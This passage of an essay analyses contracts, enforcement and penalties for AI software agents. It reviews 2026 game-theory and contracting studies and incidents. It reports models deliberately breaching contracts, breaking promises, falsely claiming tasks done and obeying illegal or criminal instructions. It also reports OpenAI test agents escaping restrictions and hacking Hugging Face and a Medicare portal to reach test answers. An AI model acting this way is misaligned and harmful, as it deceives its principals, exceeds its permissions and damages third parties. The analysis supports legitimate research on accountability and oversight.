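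- **Mediators.** A model could let a program choose its action. The program's rule was public, such as "give if both players use me, and keep if only one does". The models proposed these programs and voted on them, as they did with contracts.
- **Repetition.** The same players met again, with an 80% chance of another round each time. This is well above the one-half that the cap swap requires.
- **Reputation.** Players changed partners every round but could see a new partner's last few games. In one version, they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

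The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The paper reports the overall averages on this scale, but the figures for each game are converted from its raw payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
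| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated at all often. Contracts had the highest average and worked reasonably well in every game, although repetition did better in the trust game. Their advantage was largest in the public goods game, where each model dealt with two others at once.

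Contracts worked well partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made contributing at least as profitable as refusing, whatever the other players did. Once such a contract was in force, even a weak model could pick the right action. A mediator helps only if the players choose to use it, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often did not.

The average payoff across players can be high even when one player does badly. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned an average of 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. Its results varied widely between runs, so the exact figure is unreliable. But in some games, a person who relied on that model would have been better off if it had refused to sign.

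The poor results for reputation are surprising, because the diamond and cotton trades relied heavily on it. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. (Only the first round had partners without a record, so this may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation over time.) More information about past games worsened the results, and so did a higher chance of further rounds, which in theory should help.

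### Why good outcomes are possible but not certain

These differences don't come from what the mechanisms can achieve in theory. Tewolde and colleagues proved that contracts and mediators can both support an outcome as an equilibrium if it is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation with the longer record can do the same if further rounds are likely enough.

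For contracts, the proof uses a strategy much like grim trigger. Every player proposes the same contract, votes only for it and signs it. The contract makes the others pay a large sum to anyone who cooperates. If a different contract wins, or someone refuses to sign, they all defect. Under this contract, cooperation is the best choice whatever the others do, and the payments cancel out when everyone cooperates. Refusing to sign only leads to the bad outcome in which everyone defects.

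Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. If Rose is going to reject every contract, Bill's signature has no effect, so he loses nothing by refusing too, and the same is true for Rose if Bill refuses. Haupt and colleagues' system rules out such outcomes, but it lets the proposer take the whole gain.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that got higher payoffs. They started with equal shares of each model and, over 1,000 steps, increased the shares of those with above-average payoffs. Without a mechanism, this drove out the more cooperative models and cut the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.02. With contracts, mediators or repetition, it raised the average payoff to at least 0.99. They couldn't run this calculation for reputation.

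Models that exploit others can do well at first, then do worse as the models they exploit become rare. Under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff when all six models were equally common, but it finished second from last. The simulation assumes that users care only about points and that the models never change. Still, it suggests that contracts outperformed repetition mainly in groups that included poor players, since the gap almost disappeared once those players were gone.

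### Contracts that cover only part of a deal

In CoopEval, a contract could attach a payment to every possible action. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studied a game called CT-Bench, in which contracts were usually incomplete.

Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of 16 squares. Entering a red square uses up a red chip, and entering a blue square uses up a blue one. Each player starts with two green chips for the start and goal squares. The rest of Red's chips are red, and the rest of Blue's are blue. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. On some boards each player needs two chips from the other, while on others Red can finish alone but Blue needs help.

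In the main version, players promise to pay for a move that the other will make later, rather than swapping chips directly. They can break that promise when the time comes. This creates the same problem as the desk sale, because one player may have to help before getting anything back.

Wyse and colleagues let the players negotiate a contract before moving. For a coded contract, another language model turned their agreement into a list of squares and who would provide the chips for each one. If both players accepted the list, the game took the chips automatically, and a player who had run out of the promised chips scored zero. For a natural-language contract, the game kept the whole negotiation, and the other model read it at each turn to judge whether the agreement covered the move.

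On boards where each player needed the other, both players finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and 46% with a natural-language one. Mistakes by the judge don't seem to explain the low rate with natural-language contracts, since it made only 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, but that count excludes any moves it wrongly refused.

Wyse and colleagues instead blame the players' behavior after signing. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the two players needed four chips from each other in total, so they had to arrange the rest during play. They proposed about 3.0 further deals per game and accepted 1.4 of them with coded contracts, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with natural-language contracts. Players who refused a further deal cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time under natural-language contracts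 and 74% under coded ones. They seem to have assumed that a contract in words had settled everything, while a short list of squares made the gaps easier to see.

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart also argued that adding a clause to a contract can do harm. In their theory the harm comes from disagreement, whereas these players stopped looking for further deals.

Coded contracts helped some models more than others. Across all boards, the share of games in which both players finished rose from 43% to 76% for GPT-4.1, from 44% to 80% for Qwen-3-235B and from 26% to 68% for Qwen-3-30B. It hardly changed for the other three models, for which both players had finished in at least 71% of games without contracts. Each model played only against a copy of itself, and all but GPT-4.1 played each board once per type of contract.

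Contracts also helped less when players swapped chips immediately than when they promised to deliver them later. Averaged over all boards, both players finished 65% of the time without a contract and 71% with a coded one when swaps were immediate, compared with 60% and 79% when promises were delayed. This fits Greif's view that enforcement is necessary because of delay.

### Who gained on unequal boards

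On boards where only Blue needed help, coded contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but didn't significantly change Red's. Red was in the stronger position and could have charged for its help, but in 49% of these contracts the two sides agreed to pay for the same number of squares.

A third type of contract let players promise each other a share of the 20 points for finishing. Blue could then give Red points directly, and the models bargained harder. On 39% of the unequal boards, the contract promised points to only one player. Red also did better when it knew how much Blue needed it. When GPT-4.1 played both sides, Red negotiated a net transfer of 12.9 points from Blue if the players could see each other's position and chips, and 5.1 if they couldn't.

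A contract is of little use to someone who relies on a software agent if it leaves them no better off, even if it raises the combined total. On the unequal boards without contracts, no model got both players a higher score than they could have reached alone. With coded contracts, this happened in only about 6% of games. The models had been told to pursue their own scores, so Red's generosity looks more like poor bargaining than kindness.

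### Enforcement that never fails

In all three studies, enforcement was free, certain and built into the game. The computer tracked every action, calculated who owed what and collected it immediately, so nobody had to detect or prove a breach. CoopEval's instructions set no limit on the payments a contract could name, and no court struck out a large one as a penalty. If a player owed more points than it had earned, its score went below zero. The studies therefore show what contracts between these models would do if enforcement were perfect, but not how to build anything close to that outside a game.

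Because enforcement was perfect, the remaining failures must have come from the steps before or after it, such as proposing poor terms, refusing to sign or misjudging what to do afterwards. Better enforcement wouldn't have helped the players who mistook a partial contract for a complete one.

The benefit of these contracts would also not fall in proportion to how often a real court enforces them. With a payment of 2 in the cap swap, giving is the best choice only if the victim collects more than half the time. A drop from certain collection to 60% would therefore make no difference, while a drop to 40% would remove the whole benefit. Bohnet and colleagues varied the chance of enforcement in their work with people, but none of these three studies did.

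## Experiments with unenforced promises between software agents

A model can't break a contract in a game that collects every payment automatically, but most real contracts can be broken, and the victim then has to decide whether to sue. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) built ContractSim, a test in which two language models negotiate a supply contract in ordinary English and then choose whether to keep it, with nothing to enforce it.

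In the main version, a customer orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer under an 11-week contract. The customer pays in the six odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers food in the five even-numbered ones, so the last payment is due after the last delivery. The customer has $200 to spend, and the caterer starts with $20 or $40. In the harder versions, ingredient prices fluctuate, part of an order may go missing and stock spoils, and only the caterer sees this. Once the two sides agree, they can't talk, renegotiate or get a refund.

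Sajja and colleagues paired Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in every combination, and 159 of 162 negotiations ended in a contract. When nothing was uncertain, the contracts were close to the best available. Overall, though, about 15% of the time models accepted deals that left them worse off than no deal. In the version with the most uncertainty and the smallest gains from trade, only three of the nine pairings reached contracts that on average benefited both sides. A simple program that started with a high demand and slowly conceded did better.

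None of the contracts covered what would happen if the caterer failed to deliver what it had promised. The models had no drafting costs, so Shavell's explanation that such costs lead parties to leave out clauses doesn't apply here. The models added such clauses when the prompts suggested them, but this hardly improved the contracts.

### Three ways to perform a contract

Sajja and colleagues calculated three strategies to compare the models with. A *rational complier* earns as much as it can while keeping the contract. For a caterer, this means a 95% chance of keeping it where possible, because bad luck can leave any caterer short of ingredients. A *rational exploiter* does whatever earns the most against a partner who always complies. An exploiting customer never pays, and an exploiting caterer takes the payments and buys no ingredients. A *conditional complier* keeps the contract until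 the other side breaks it, then stops performing for good, like a player using grim trigger.

Sajja and colleagues would like software to practice conditional compliance, but a purely self-interested party wouldn't comply at the end of a single contract. A customer who keeps the last payment loses nothing, because the caterer has no more food to withhold. They show that complying is rational if the parties expect enough further contracts. It is also rational for a party that can commit itself to a plan the other side can see, because nobody would sign with a party that visibly planned to cheat. This second condition is hard to meet in practice, since a caterer can't normally read the instructions a customer has given its software.

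### How often the models broke contracts

To test performance separately from negotiation, Sajja and colleagues generated 180 contracts and had each model carry them out with the three calculated strategies as partners. The models therefore hadn't negotiated the contracts they were breaking. The table shows how often each one broke the contract first when its partner was a conditional complier:

| | As customer | As caterer |
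|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% |
| Conditional complier | 0% | 3% |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid until all the food had arrived and then withheld the final payment. It gained an average of about $166 per contract in money and the value of the food, compared with $144 for a conditional complier. In one game, Claude Opus 5, as the caterer, stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. It reasoned that losing the payment would cost less than performing.

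Breaches like the caterer's can be wasteful. In the version with fixed prices and low values, one of each dish costs $8 to make and is worth $21 to the customer. If only $5 is still unpaid, the caterer saves $3 by not delivering, and the customer loses $16. Expectation damages would be $16, so delivery would be the better choice for the caterer even if a court collected them only one time in five.

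Ordinary damages do much less to deter GPT-5.6 Sol's usual breach, which is withholding payment. A customer who keeps $5 owes $5, so keeping it is profitable on average unless the caterer is certain to collect. Interest, legal costs or a damaged reputation would have to remove that profit.

The breach rate barely changed as the chance that a careful caterer could fulfil the contract rose from 55% to 95%. Clauses that excused some shortfalls didn't lower it. Another language model read the reasoning behind the breaches and classed 94% of the customers' as deliberate, but only 56% of the caterers'. The main exception was Gemini 3.6 Flash, which as a caterer mostly breached because it planned badly and ran out of ingredients or cash. It also earned less in that role than the conditional complier did.

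When the partner broke the contract first, the models protected themselves in at least 89% of games by no longer carrying out their own side. However, Claude Opus 5 lost about $20 as a caterer before it gave up on a customer who never paid.

Adding a single instruction to the prompt greatly reduced breaches. One instruction told the model to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally, and another told it that it was in a repeated game and might lose future contracts with the same partner. These instructions cut the rate of breach to between 2.8% and 13.1%. When the prompt included both, customers' earnings fell towards those of the conditional complier, and caterers earned considerably less than the conditional complier. Advice to plan ahead had no significant effect.

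A customer interested only in money should care about future contracts. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about $22 by breaching, while each later contract would be worth about $144 to an honest customer. If the caterer never again deals with a customer who cheated, paying earns more than breaching whenever the chance of another contract is above about 13%. But the prompt gave no such figures, so the models may have taken the sentence as a hint about what the user wanted.

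The setting may also matter. Sajja and colleagues rewrote the catering game as hotel cleaning, with every sum multiplied by 100, and as AI hosting, with every sum multiplied by 1,000. Claude Opus 5 broke contracts first in 57% of the AI hosting games and 32% of the equivalent catering games, averaged over both roles and all partners, although the researchers describe the results as consistent across the three settings. The experiment can't show whether the subject or the larger sums made the difference.

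### Promises in one-move games

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on much simpler promises. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced they would do in a game, then let it choose its action privately. Across six games, the models broke 56.6% of these promises on average. Rates ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

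Many of the broken promises harmed nobody. In one game, a group's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, and effort reduces a player's own payoff. A player who promised an effort of 5 wastes effort by keeping that promise if another player promised only 2. On average, models broke their promises 73% of the time when they could profit without harming the group, and 38% of the time when profiting would harm it.

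Breaking a promise in the public goods game is closer to a breach of contract, because every profitable deviation harms the other players. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke their promise in 83% of the game's scenarios. The assigned promises were spread evenly from 0 to 5 tokens, so a model that broke every promise to contribute anything would have the same rate. Qwen3-30B kept all of its promises in this game. In the CoopEval tests, where nobody made promises, a Qwen3-30B model hardly ever cooperated without a contract or some other mechanism, so an unenforced promise may be enough to make some models cooperate.

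Shi and colleagues also report that most models usually broke promises without mentioning it in their reasoning. They interpret this as the models pursuing the payoff without reflection. However, the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", so a model may have considered that it was breaking a promise without mentioning it.

### Promises that software can't keep, or drops too easily

Some promises fail without any decision to break them. A chatbot that answers "I'll remind you tomorrow" may run only when the user writes to it, so the reminder would never come. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services to four small models that anyone can download, and to GPT-6.1 Sol. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, the small ones failed in 45.9% of their replies, either promising something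 impossible or falsely reporting a task as done. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, although it also judged the replies, including its own. Even when they had a suitable tool, all five models sometimes made a promise without using it.

These promises were made to users, but a program could make the same mistake with another program. Threatening the software with a penalty would be pointless, because it hasn't chosen to breach. The firm that runs the software knows which tools it has, so it can check for impossible promises in advance. Tang and colleagues found that telling the small models when they would run cut failures nearly in half if the models had no way to do the task, but made no difference if they had a scheduling tool. An automatic checker that caught and rewrote bad replies removed most failures, and caused fewer needless refusals than instructing the models to use the tool or decline.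 A firm that would be liable for such promises has a reason to pay for the checker.

Software agents may also be wrong about who can cancel a promise. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) had an AI office assistant promise an employee to do something, such as book a room, and then had someone tell it to cancel. With no policy on who could cancel, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs when a colleague with no say told it to. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B made the opposite mistake, carrying out the promise in 69% of runs after the employee who had asked for it cancelled.

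A paragraph explaining who could cancel a promise largely stopped the larger models from getting this wrong, but not the smaller ones. Keeping a running record of promises stopped most of the models tested from carrying out cancelled ones. In a commercial deal, a supplier whose software let an outsider cancel a delivery would normally still owe the buyer that delivery.

### Whether the models were only following orders

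The ContractSim prompts told the caterer that its priority was "maximizing your profit", defined as payments received minus spending on ingredients. That definition excludes damages, reputation and the value of keeping one's word. Shi and colleagues likewise told models to maximize their payout. A human employee with the same instructions could withhold the last payment and reasonably claim to have done as asked, so the experiments may have measured obedience more than dishonesty.

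The effect of one extra sentence supports this objection, because a model strongly inclined to cheat would not stop so readily. But models with identical instructions behaved very differently, and differences in their ability to identify a profitable breach can explain only part of this. Qwen3-30B didn't need sophisticated reasoning to work out that it could keep its tokens.

Models also differ in whether they follow orders that conflict with the law. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) describes a simulated labor market in which an employer eventually could not meet its cost target while paying the legal minimum wage. Five of eight models then paid an illegal wage. In a separate trading task, all eight obeyed the rules while their target was achievable, but once no lawful trade could meet it, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested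 16 models that were told to protect a company's profits. Twelve followed criminal instructions at least half the time, and the other four resisted.

Many of the breaches in ContractSim therefore probably happened because the agents were following instructions. Still, a firm that doesn't tell its software to keep contracts can't assume that it will do so when breaking them would be more profitable.

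### What obedience means for penalties on the principal

Penalizing the principal could work well if the software mostly does what its principal wants, even if penalties have no effect on the software itself. A firm that expects to lose more from breaches than it gains can add a sentence to the prompt telling the software not to breach. In ContractSim, this would cost a customer roughly the $22 per contract that it had been gaining by cheating.

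The firm first has to know that its software breaks contracts. If its managers look only at results, they will see GPT-5.6 Sol getting about 15% more out of each contract than an honest customer. A lawsuit would alert them, but a caterer who is owed $5 won't sue. Even with the extra sentence, a firm with 1,000 contracts would be the first to break between 28 and 131 of them at the rates in ContractSim. The wage and trading experiments also suggest that software may not follow an instruction to obey the law if the firm sets a target that nobody can meet lawfully.

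*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) is more pessimistic. It imagines an AI system that knows all the world's laws and has the goal of "maximum profit legally", and argues that sanctions alone will fail because people may never notice some of the loopholes the system finds. In Becker's terms, the probability of paying the penalty would be close to zero, so its size would hardly matter. ContractSim offers little evidence for or against this prediction about future systems, because a missing payment is about the easiest breach to notice.

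### Whether the models respond to penalties themselves

A firm could also tell its software how much a breach would cost and let the software factor that into its decisions. No published experiment seems to have tested whether language models keep more contracts when the damages for breach, or the chance of having to pay them, are higher, and ContractSim had no penalties.

The closest test concerns a regulatory fine. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose a supplier of printer toner for a company. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers, and the cheapest of these charged $5,200. An uncertified supplier charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. Some prompts mentioned no fine, while others mentioned a fine of $2,400 with an "unlikely" audit, $4,800 with a "possible" one, or $7,200 with a "likely" one.

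When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, the models chose a certified supplier 98% of the time on average. Adding the small, unlikely fine reduced this to 84%. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%, while five models stayed at 100%. Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so it was profitable on average with or without the fine. In Becker's model, adding a fine can't make a violation more attractive. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to the Haifa day-care fine. As in Haifa, stating a small penalty may have implied that nothing worse would happen.

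A large fine didn't always produce compliance either. With a $7,200 fine, a company that cares only about money should comply if its chance of being fined is above one in three, and the prompt described an audit as likely. But when the models were also told that certification wasn't mandatory, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier only 18% of the time, while five other models did so at least 90% of the time. The size of the fine and the likelihood of an audit always rose together, so the experiment can't show which of them affects a model's choice.

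These results suggest that a firm is more likely to get its software to comply by stating the rule plainly than by passing on the threat. But stating the rule wasn't reliable on its own, because models also broke it when a manager authorized an exception or an employee cited a tight budget.

Evidence from outside the law suggests that severity may matter more to models than probability. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) measured how often four models checked for danger before acting. o3's rate of checking rose from 15% to 89% as the possible harm rose from negligible to high. Changing the probability of harm moved the models' rates by at most 21 percentage points, even though they usually explained their choices in terms of expected value. If models treated penalties the same way, a heavy fine imposed rarely would influence them more than a light fine imposed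 often, even if the expected sanction were the same. Nobody has tested this, and harm to others differs from a fine on the model's principal.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis in which a cue that someone was overseeing the task cut GPT-5.6's cheating rate from 97% to 75% but had no significant effect on a DeepSeek model or a Qwen model.

Letting models punish each other has so far reduced cooperation. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), models could pay to reduce another player's score, and contributions to the group fell furthest among the models that spent the most on punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found that adding punishment lowered cooperation. Renaming the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no difference that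 could explain the drop, which the paper attributes to the cost of punishing. The models often punished the wrong players, so a player had little reason to expect that cooperating would protect it from punishment.

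## Software agents in real transactions and real incidents

In the experiments described so far, software agents traded points, chips or imaginary pizza. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let them trade its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office. Each volunteer spent less than ten minutes telling Claude, Anthropic's language model, what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Claude then posted offers, haggled and closed deals for all of them on the office chat system without asking for approval. It made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the volunteers later met to hand over the goods.

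### A loss that people didn't notice

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time and didn't reveal which one was real until the end. Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, represented everyone in the real version and one other. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

Anthropic compared sales of the same item across versions and estimated that sellers got $2.68 more with Opus than with Haiku, and that buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. In one case Opus got $65 for a broken folding bike that Haiku sold to the same buyer for $38. Telling the software to bargain hard made no significant difference. The estimates may be a little high, because they cover only completed sales and Opus may have been better at finding promising deals.

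The volunteers rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06, though deals that were unfair in opposite directions could cancel out in these averages. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. With so few people, that split could easily be chance, but it could also mean that a modest majority noticed a difference. Still, the volunteers could see all four sets of results when they answered, whereas someone who sells a bike for $38 in an ordinary market never finds out that another program would have got $65.

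A low price isn't a breach of contract. The law treats the program's deal as the seller's own, so the seller agreed to $38. But suppose a company charges customers for its strongest model and secretly gives them a weaker one. Each customer loses about $2.50 per trade, and nothing about any trade looks wrong. Over a million trades the customers lose $2.5 million, but the company's expected sanction is close to zero because courts act only when somebody complains. Anthropic could measure the loss only because it ran the same market several times and assigned the models at random. Customers can't run a test like that themselves, though a regulator could.

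Outsiders can also lose money without noticing. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a purchasing program, told to find the lowest price, agrees with other buyers' programs to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. The firm using it could face an antitrust investigation, and then a dispute with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the agreement. But suppliers would see only low offers, and the buyers would have no reason to report the agreement.

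Project Deal is much weaker evidence about whether strangers would keep the deals their software makes. Anthropic handled the money itself, giving each volunteer a $100 gift card adjusted for what they had bought and sold, so no buyer could fail to pay. The volunteers were coworkers and handed over the goods in person. One told Claude that he wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler" because he worked with the other traders. A seller who kept the bike would have had to explain this to a colleague, much as a diamond dealer would have had to explain an unpaid debt to the club. The goods were also cheap, so cheating would have earned very little.

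American law has covered the making of contracts between programs for decades, so Anthropic's conclusion that legal frameworks for models that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet" is too strong on that point. It is closer to the truth for customers with complaints about their own software.

### What the bank can see

People who buy from strangers online usually rely on their bank rather than a court. If a customer disputes a card payment and the bank agrees, it can take the money back from the shop. This costs the customer almost nothing, so even a small purchase is worth disputing.

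When a software agent does the shopping, it is hard to prove what the customer authorized. The bank may see only what the software spent, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), which reports on a discussion at a banking conference that November. In the case of Rose's printer, the bank would have a record of a $2,000 payment made with the right card details, but her $200 limit would be in a conversation with another company's software.

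If the bank believed every customer who claimed to have set a spending limit, anyone who regretted a purchase could get a refund at honest shops' expense. But rejecting every such claim would leave customers like Rose with losses they had tried to prevent. Danish taxpayers hardly ever misreported income that an employer had already reported. Some of the proposed dispute systems would try to provide a record that neither the customer nor the shop could alter, which might make false claims about spending limits similarly rare.

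The customer's rights also depend on the type of card. American law lets credit card customers dispute a charge for goods that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. The equivalent rules for debit cards mainly cover unauthorized payments and payments for the wrong amount, and the money has already left the customer's account. PYMNTS adds that customers who use software to shop for them may give it access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires, so a mistake could cost more than the price of one item.

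A New York enforcement lawyer at the conference argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This would make the company with the most control over the software liable, but it would also give that company a reason to interpret ambiguous instructions in its own favor.

The number of disputed payments would be a poor measure of how often shopping software goes wrong. It would include customers who only changed their minds and leave out anyone who unknowingly paid a few dollars too much.

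### The break-in at Hugging Face

Software agents can also harm people who never agreed to deal with them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well its models could attack software. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards but meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got around the restrictions, shared what they found with each other, and attacked Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

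In economic terms this was more like an accident than a theft. OpenAI gained nothing from the break-in itself, which no human had directed. It had saved money and time by not isolating its tests properly or watching them more closely, so a penalty could have prevented the attack only by leading OpenAI to take those precautions.

One of the software agents noted in its written reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. This resembles the wage and trading experiments with targets that no lawful action could meet. Many of the agents had already found the answers they needed by cheating, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. They kept attacking because they wrongly assumed that those answers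 weren't enough to pass.

Here the duty has to come from general law. The federal law against hacking is a poor fit because nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16 under two broader state laws. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), one prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers *public nuisance*, meaning interference with rights a community shares.

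Hugging Face noticed the attack, announced it on July 16 and reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI reports that one of its security alerts led it to the software agents' activity on July 19, and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

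**Proof.** OpenAI has published a technical report on the break-in, so the state will have little trouble proving that it happened. The state also has to show that OpenAI acted unlawfully, and the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own account gives that claim some support. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw software agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant that activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

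OpenAI holds most of the remaining evidence. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, the company told investigators it had lost control of software agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's description of the company's answers to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson said in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

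Much of the state's case comes from what OpenAI has admitted, and a firm that expects to be sued over the incidents it finds has a reason not to look for them. A penalty for concealment can correct this incentive if it is larger than the penalty for the incident and if investigators have a fair chance of discovering what the firm concealed. The complaint does treat misleading the public about safety as a separate violation.

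By early December the court had not ruled on the suit. The state brought it even though the victim, Hugging Face, did not seem eager to punish anyone. The Record quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as believing there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, and OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models with fewer restrictions. A public enforcer is useful in such a case because a firm may prefer a good relationship with a powerful company to a lawsuit, and that choice doesn't protect the next victim.

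**Collection.** OpenAI can afford to pay, but the amount is very uncertain. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI organizations. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is unlikely to change how a company of that size runs its tests. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled, and a million misled customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The state is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for orders to change OpenAI's practices. An order could matter more than a small fine, because OpenAI couldn't simply pay and continue as before.

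It is hard to tell from this case whether the threat of penalties deters such harm. The laws California is using already existed in July and didn't prevent the attack, but any attacks they did prevent would have left no trace. OpenAI shut away the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its training and tightened its safeguards months before the suit. It may have done so partly from fear of legal action, but it also had its reputation to protect, and the same agents had broken into its own systems.

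### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face itself discovered the attack on its systems, but the Australian government learned of an earlier break-in only because OpenAI reported it 83 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates, using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

Early on June 19, an OpenAI software agent running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. As in the Hugging Face incident, the software turned to an unauthorized method when it couldn't complete its task, but this time the task was ordinary research rather than a hacking test.

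OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The government therefore could not investigate the breach or hold anyone responsible for almost three months, because it did not know about the breach until the email arrived. Even OpenAI did not know for much of that time. The government then needed proof of how serious the breach was, and the main early source of evidence was OpenAI, the company that had caused it. Information Age quotes OpenAI's assurance that its review "found no evidence" of access to patient records or personal information. *OpenAI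 agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, likewise said no personal information was believed to have been accessed. There may have been more to find, since *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

The breach led to a taskforce, a rapid review by government agencies and a stronger push for an AI safety law in 2027. None of these requires OpenAI to pay for the June breach. In its complaint, California mentions attacks on foreign government databases of health information, probably including this one, but a win for California wouldn't compensate Australia.

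Collecting compensation would probably be the easiest step, because OpenAI has the money to pay and doesn't want to lose Australian customers. But if the software took no personal information, compensation might cover little more than the cost of investigating the breach and repairing the portal. A payment that small would give OpenAI little reason to watch its software more closely.

Albanese complained most about the delay, which he called "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Late reporting is also much easier to penalize than the breach itself. No person chose to break into the portal, and OpenAI could argue about whether anyone should have foreseen the breach. But people at OpenAI knew about it by August 12 and did not send the email until September 10. A court could establish both dates from the company's own records, and the company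 could have sent the email within a day.

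## Proposals to extend legal enforcement to software agents

The threat of a fine could lead people at OpenAI to report a break-in sooner, but no court can fine the software agent that broke into the Medicare portal, because a program can't own money under current law. Kolt argues that this is one of several reasons the usual ways of controlling human agents may fail with software. Employers reward good work, monitor their employees and punish misconduct, all of which are harder when the agent is a program.

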